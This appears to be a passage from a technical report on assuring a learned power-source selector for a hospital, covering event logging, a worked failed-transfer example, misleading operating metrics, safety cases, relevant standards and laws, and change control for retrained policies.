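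Engineers can restore traceability in two ways. They can turn the requirement into a query and attach a verifier's proof to the network's fingerprint. The auditor then inspects the query, the set of inputs it covers and the result, without interpreting the weights. Or they can assign the requirement to a fixed component, such as a shield or a Simplex switch, whose code the auditor can read. Slagel and colleagues use the second method in NASA's framework, since they treat the policy as a black box.

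Training records are a weaker substitute. The reward formula, the data and the random seed show how the supplier produced the network, but not what it does in a particular state.

Backward traceability, from the policy to its requirements, is harder to restore because nobody can say which requirement a given weight serves. For example, the policy might have learned to treat Sundays differently even though no requirement calls for it. Removing the calendar from its inputs helps, but the policy could still recognise a Sunday from the low load in the offices.

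### What to record about each switch

Someone who wasn't there must be able to reconstruct a transfer of control from the log. The table lists the minimum the log must record for a learned selector with a run-time monitor.

| Field | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Time, from one shared clock | To put the events in order |
| Measured values for every source | To repeat the validity tests |
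| Validity flags and latches | To see which sources the selector could choose |
| Policy version and fingerprint | To connect the decision to its proofs and trials |
| Proposed action | To separate the policy's choice from any override |
| Monitor score and threshold | To see whether the monitor should have intervened |
| Selected source | To compare the choice with the priority order |
| Switch position and voltage at the load | To confirm that the transfer happened |

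The log needs both the measured values and their flags. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, the altimeter's value was wrong but flagged as good, and a log with only the value or only the flag would not have shown the contradiction. The log also needs to record why a value is missing. Rules for vehicle event data recorders, published on EUR-Lex, require the recorder to store the failure state when a sensor has failed. Otherwise, a blank field could mean a broken sensor, a broken recorder or no sensor at all.

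The confirmation must come from a separate measurement. If the selector logs "battery connected" as soon as it sends the command, the entry proves only that the selector sent the command. The recorder also needs its own power supply because the transfers that matter most happen during outages.

An auditor who has all the inputs and the right version of the network can rerun it and check that it produces the same proposal. If it doesn't, the log is missing an input or lists the wrong version. If the network has internal memory, the log must include that too. A replay is better evidence than an explanation that a language model writes afterwards. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a control system in which a reviewer likewise audits the recorded rule decisions and confirmations instead of a language model's account of itself.

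Automated cars will carry a comparable recorder under new UN rules. According to TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, the recorder helps investigators determine whether the car or a person was driving, and whether the car followed the correct procedure when it fell back to a minimal risk condition. An April 2026 amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it.

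A recorder that saves data only around a trigger misses the occasions when the system should have switched but didn't. This may be hard to avoid in cars, because images take up so much space. The hospital can keep a complete log. At 200 bytes per record and ten records a second, it would take up about 173 megabytes a day, or 63 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory card.

### A correct selection and a failed transfer

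In the next log, the learned policy proposes a source, and a fixed check forwards the proposal only if that source is valid. The grid fails at time zero. Policy version 14 runs throughout, and the monitor's threshold is 0.80.

| Time (s) | Grid | Battery | Diesel | Proposed / selected | Monitor score | Battery switch | Voltage at load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 99%, valid | 212 kWh, valid | Stopped | Grid / grid | 0.12 | Open | 99% |
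| 0.0 | 2%, valid | 212 kWh, valid | Stopped | Grid / grid | 0.15 | Open | 2% |
| 0.1 | 2%, invalid | 212 kWh, valid | Stopped | Battery / battery | 0.31 | Open, close command sent | 0% |
| 0.2 | 2%, invalid | 212 kWh, valid | Stopped | Battery / battery | 0.31 | Open | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2%, invalid | 212 kWh, latched | Starting | Diesel / none | 0.58 | Open | 0% |
| 15.5 | 0%, invalid | 212 kWh, latched | 97%, valid | Diesel / diesel | 0.44 | Open | 0% |
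| 15.6 | 0%, invalid | 212 kWh, latched | 97%, valid | Diesel / diesel | 0.44 | Open | 97% |

At 0.1 seconds the grid was invalid and the battery valid, so the battery was the correct choice and there was nothing for the monitor to flag. But the battery switch should have closed by 0.2 seconds and never did. At 0.5 seconds the selector timed out, latched the battery and started the engine. The theatres had no usable power for 15.6 seconds, about 31 times the limit.

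Without the last two columns, the battery would appear to have failed. With only a record of commands, the transfer would appear to have worked at first. A voltage reading from the battery's own terminals would settle where the fault was. If the voltage stayed normal, the fault was in the switch or its wiring.

The diagnosis affects the repair. The hospital should fix the switch, test any others of the same model, and leave the policy unchanged. If the supplier labelled this outage a battery failure and retrained the policy on it, the policy might learn to avoid a healthy battery.

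### Operating measures and how they mislead

An auditor can't read millions of records, so operators summarise them. Four measures are useful, but each can improve while the system gets worse.

**Interventions per hour** is how often the monitor or switch takes control from the policy. A falling rate may mean a better policy or a looser threshold. Suppose the monitor intervened 40 times in March with a threshold of 0.80, and 12 times in April with a threshold of 0.90. Because the log contains every score, the auditor can apply March's threshold to April's data. If the score went above 0.80 on 41 separate times in April, the policy has not improved. This comparison is approximate, because intervening at 0.80 in April would have changed what happened next.

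The rate also depends on how long the fallback keeps control. If a policy triggers one intervention for every hour it is in charge, the system records 0.86 interventions per hour when the fallback holds control for ten minutes each time, but only 0.04 when it holds control for a day. Dividing the number of interventions by only the hours under the policy's control removes this effect.

**Time in fallback** shows how much of the policy's benefit the hospital loses. A low figure is reassuring only if the monitor works, since a monitor that never raises an alarm produces the lowest figure. The total also doesn't show when fallback occurred. A share of 0.1% is about nine hours a year, which matters far more during outages than on quiet nights.

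**Failed transfers** should be reported with the number of attempts, because a year with no failures may also have had no transfers. Planned tests should be counted separately from real outages. If 48 planned tests succeed and one of two real outages ends in a failed transfer, the overall failure rate is 2%, but the rate in real outages is 50%. Two outages are too few for a reliable estimate, but the combined rate would hide the problem.

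**Unexplained returns** are returns to a preferred source when the log doesn't show that the return conditions were met, such as a return to the grid after two minutes instead of the required five. Some will turn out to be correct returns with incomplete log entries. Faulty returns that the log records as normal are harder to notice. If a programmer makes the selector log "conditions normal" whenever no other reason applies, the count of unexplained returns falls to zero, but the faulty returns continue.

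### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of claims, evidence, and reasoning that connects the two. For the hospital, the main claim might be that the theatres never lose power for more than half a second while the battery is fit. Four smaller claims support it:

1. The voltage sensor detects a grid failure within 0.1 seconds, according to its calibration record.
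2. The policy then selects the battery, according to a verifier's proof for version 14.
3. The battery switch closes within 0.1 seconds, according to the last transfer test.
4. The battery holds at least 100 kWh whenever the grid is up, because the shield forbids sales that would take it lower.

The argument is that these steps cover everything between the failure and the return of power, and that their delays total 0.2 seconds. The failed transfer disproved only the third claim, so the hospital knows which evidence to replace.

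The main criticism of safety cases is that developers write them to win approval, so they look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

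Defenders reply that a written argument gives critics specific steps to attack, whereas a pass mark doesn't. They can also argue that fixed tests suit learned systems badly, since a developer can keep training a policy until it passes the known tests. These are sound points, but a written safety case, such as the Nimrod's, can still fail unless a reviewer has the time to find the weak step and the power to refuse approval.

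### What current standards and laws require

No single document covers the policy, the switch and the fallback in detail. The table shows the position in late 2026.

| Document | Status | Policy | Switch | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269, on run-time assurance for aircraft | Published, voluntary | Treats it as untrusted | Yes | Yes |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324, on machine learning in aircraft | Still a draft | Yes | As part of the wider system | As part of the wider system |
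| European aviation guidance on machine learning | Concept papers, not binding | Yes | As a way to reduce risk | As a way to reduce risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024, voluntary | Yes | Partly | Mostly left to other car-safety standards |
| UL 4600, on autonomous products | Published, voluntary | Through the safety case | Through the safety case | Through the safety case |
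| UN regulation on automated driving | Approved by vote, not yet in force | Through the safety case | Handover to a person | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 15 | Law, with these duties postponed | Yes | Not specifically | As one option |

**ASTM F3269** is the closest match to the Simplex architecture. It describes a monitor and recovery functions around a complex function that developers can't fully verify. An auditor can use it to examine the hospital's switch and fallback, but it has little guidance on training a good policy.

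**ARP6983/ED-324** comes from a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards. It would set out how to develop and check a trained component, filling the gap that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced that a draft was open for comment in August 2025. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from the same month gave June 2026 as the target publication date, while EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, gave 31 December 2026. Grosvenor and colleagues still list the standard as in development.

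The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance uses the term *learning assurance* for planned checks on the data, the training and the finished model. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, the aviation documents all place a learned component behind an independently designed monitor. They work for a company that builds systems of this kind, so they have a stake in this reading. They also acknowledge that the documents differ in status and don't form a single certification regime.

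ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on AI components in vehicles, including their training data and performance in service. UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole product but doesn't set a minimum score for any part of it. A weak switch could therefore nominally satisfy UL 4600 if the assessor accepted a weak argument for it.

The UN regulation also relies on argument. Japan's representative told the UN forum that the regulation depends more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must have audited safety management, report on real-world performance and store safety-relevant data. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

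The draft regulation is more specific about the fallback. Some driving features rely on a person to take over, and AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, from a company that sells vehicle security, explains that the car must check that this person is ready. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". A late amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with this term in one of the draft's tables. "Mitigated" is more accurate, given Koopman's point that the risk of a stopped car need not be minimal.

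The forum approved the regulation in June 2026, and UN News expected it to take effect within about a month. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore can't take effect before late January 2027, which fits the January target a UN official gave in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

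A parallel text, the global technical regulation, serves countries such as the United States that don't use the UN's approval system. It also calls for a safety case and monitoring after deployment, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Each country must write it into national law or give notice that it can't. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the text takes a "safety assurance" approach instead of setting explicit performance figures. This leaves room for new designs, but two authorities could judge the same car differently.

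**The EU AI Act** is the only document in the table that could legally bind the hospital. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't list fields as detailed as those in the hospital's log. Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and names backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

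The list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity. It is unclear whether that covers one building's private supply. The hospital would be wise to keep the log anyway, because it couldn't have diagnosed the failed switch without the log.

### Changing an approved policy

*Change control* is the procedure for deciding whether a modified system may enter service. For a retrained policy, it could have six steps:

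1. The supplier gives the new version a number and a fingerprint, and states what changed and why.
2. Engineers list the evidence that depended on the old weights.
3. They repeat the affected proofs, trials and calibrations.
4. The new version runs beside the old one for a period and makes proposals without controlling anything.
5. Someone independent of the supplier approves or rejects it.
6. The hospital installs it and keeps the old version ready.

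The fourth step takes little effort, but the old policy still controls how full the battery is during the trial, so an auditor can't see the states that the new policy would create.

The second step saves work, because retraining affects some evidence and not the rest.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Proof about the network | Repeat it with the new weights |
| Trials without a failure | Start the count again |
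| Monitor threshold | Recalibrate it |
| Proof of the shield or Simplex switch | Still valid if the new policy stays within the assumed limits |
| Tests of switches and engines | Still valid unless the new policy uses the equipment differently |

The last row is easy to overlook. A switch rated for 100,000 operations lasts about 27 years at ten operations a day, but only 69 days at one a minute. A new policy that switches more often could wear out equipment that passed every test under the old one.

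Retraining can also hide a fault by correcting it. NRC inspectors expect a report on every departure from the design requirements, even if a later design change resolves it. The same rule would suit a learned policy. If version 14 chose the wrong source, the hospital still needs a record of the error after version 15 corrects it, because version 16 could reintroduce it.

Critics of strict change control argue that it keeps known faults in service. If approval takes six weeks and the supplier retrains every month, each version is out of date before the hospital can use it, and staff will be tempted to skip the procedure. One answer is to approve a plan in advance that states what may change, within what limits, and which checks each version must pass. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, if a high-risk system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider defined at the first assessment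 don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment.

Such a plan works for small, foreseeable changes, but it should compare each new version with the one the hospital approved as well as with the previous one. Suppose it only requires each monthly version to differ from the previous one in no more than 1% of decisions. After a year, the policy could differ from the approved version in up to 12% of decisions, even though every version passed.
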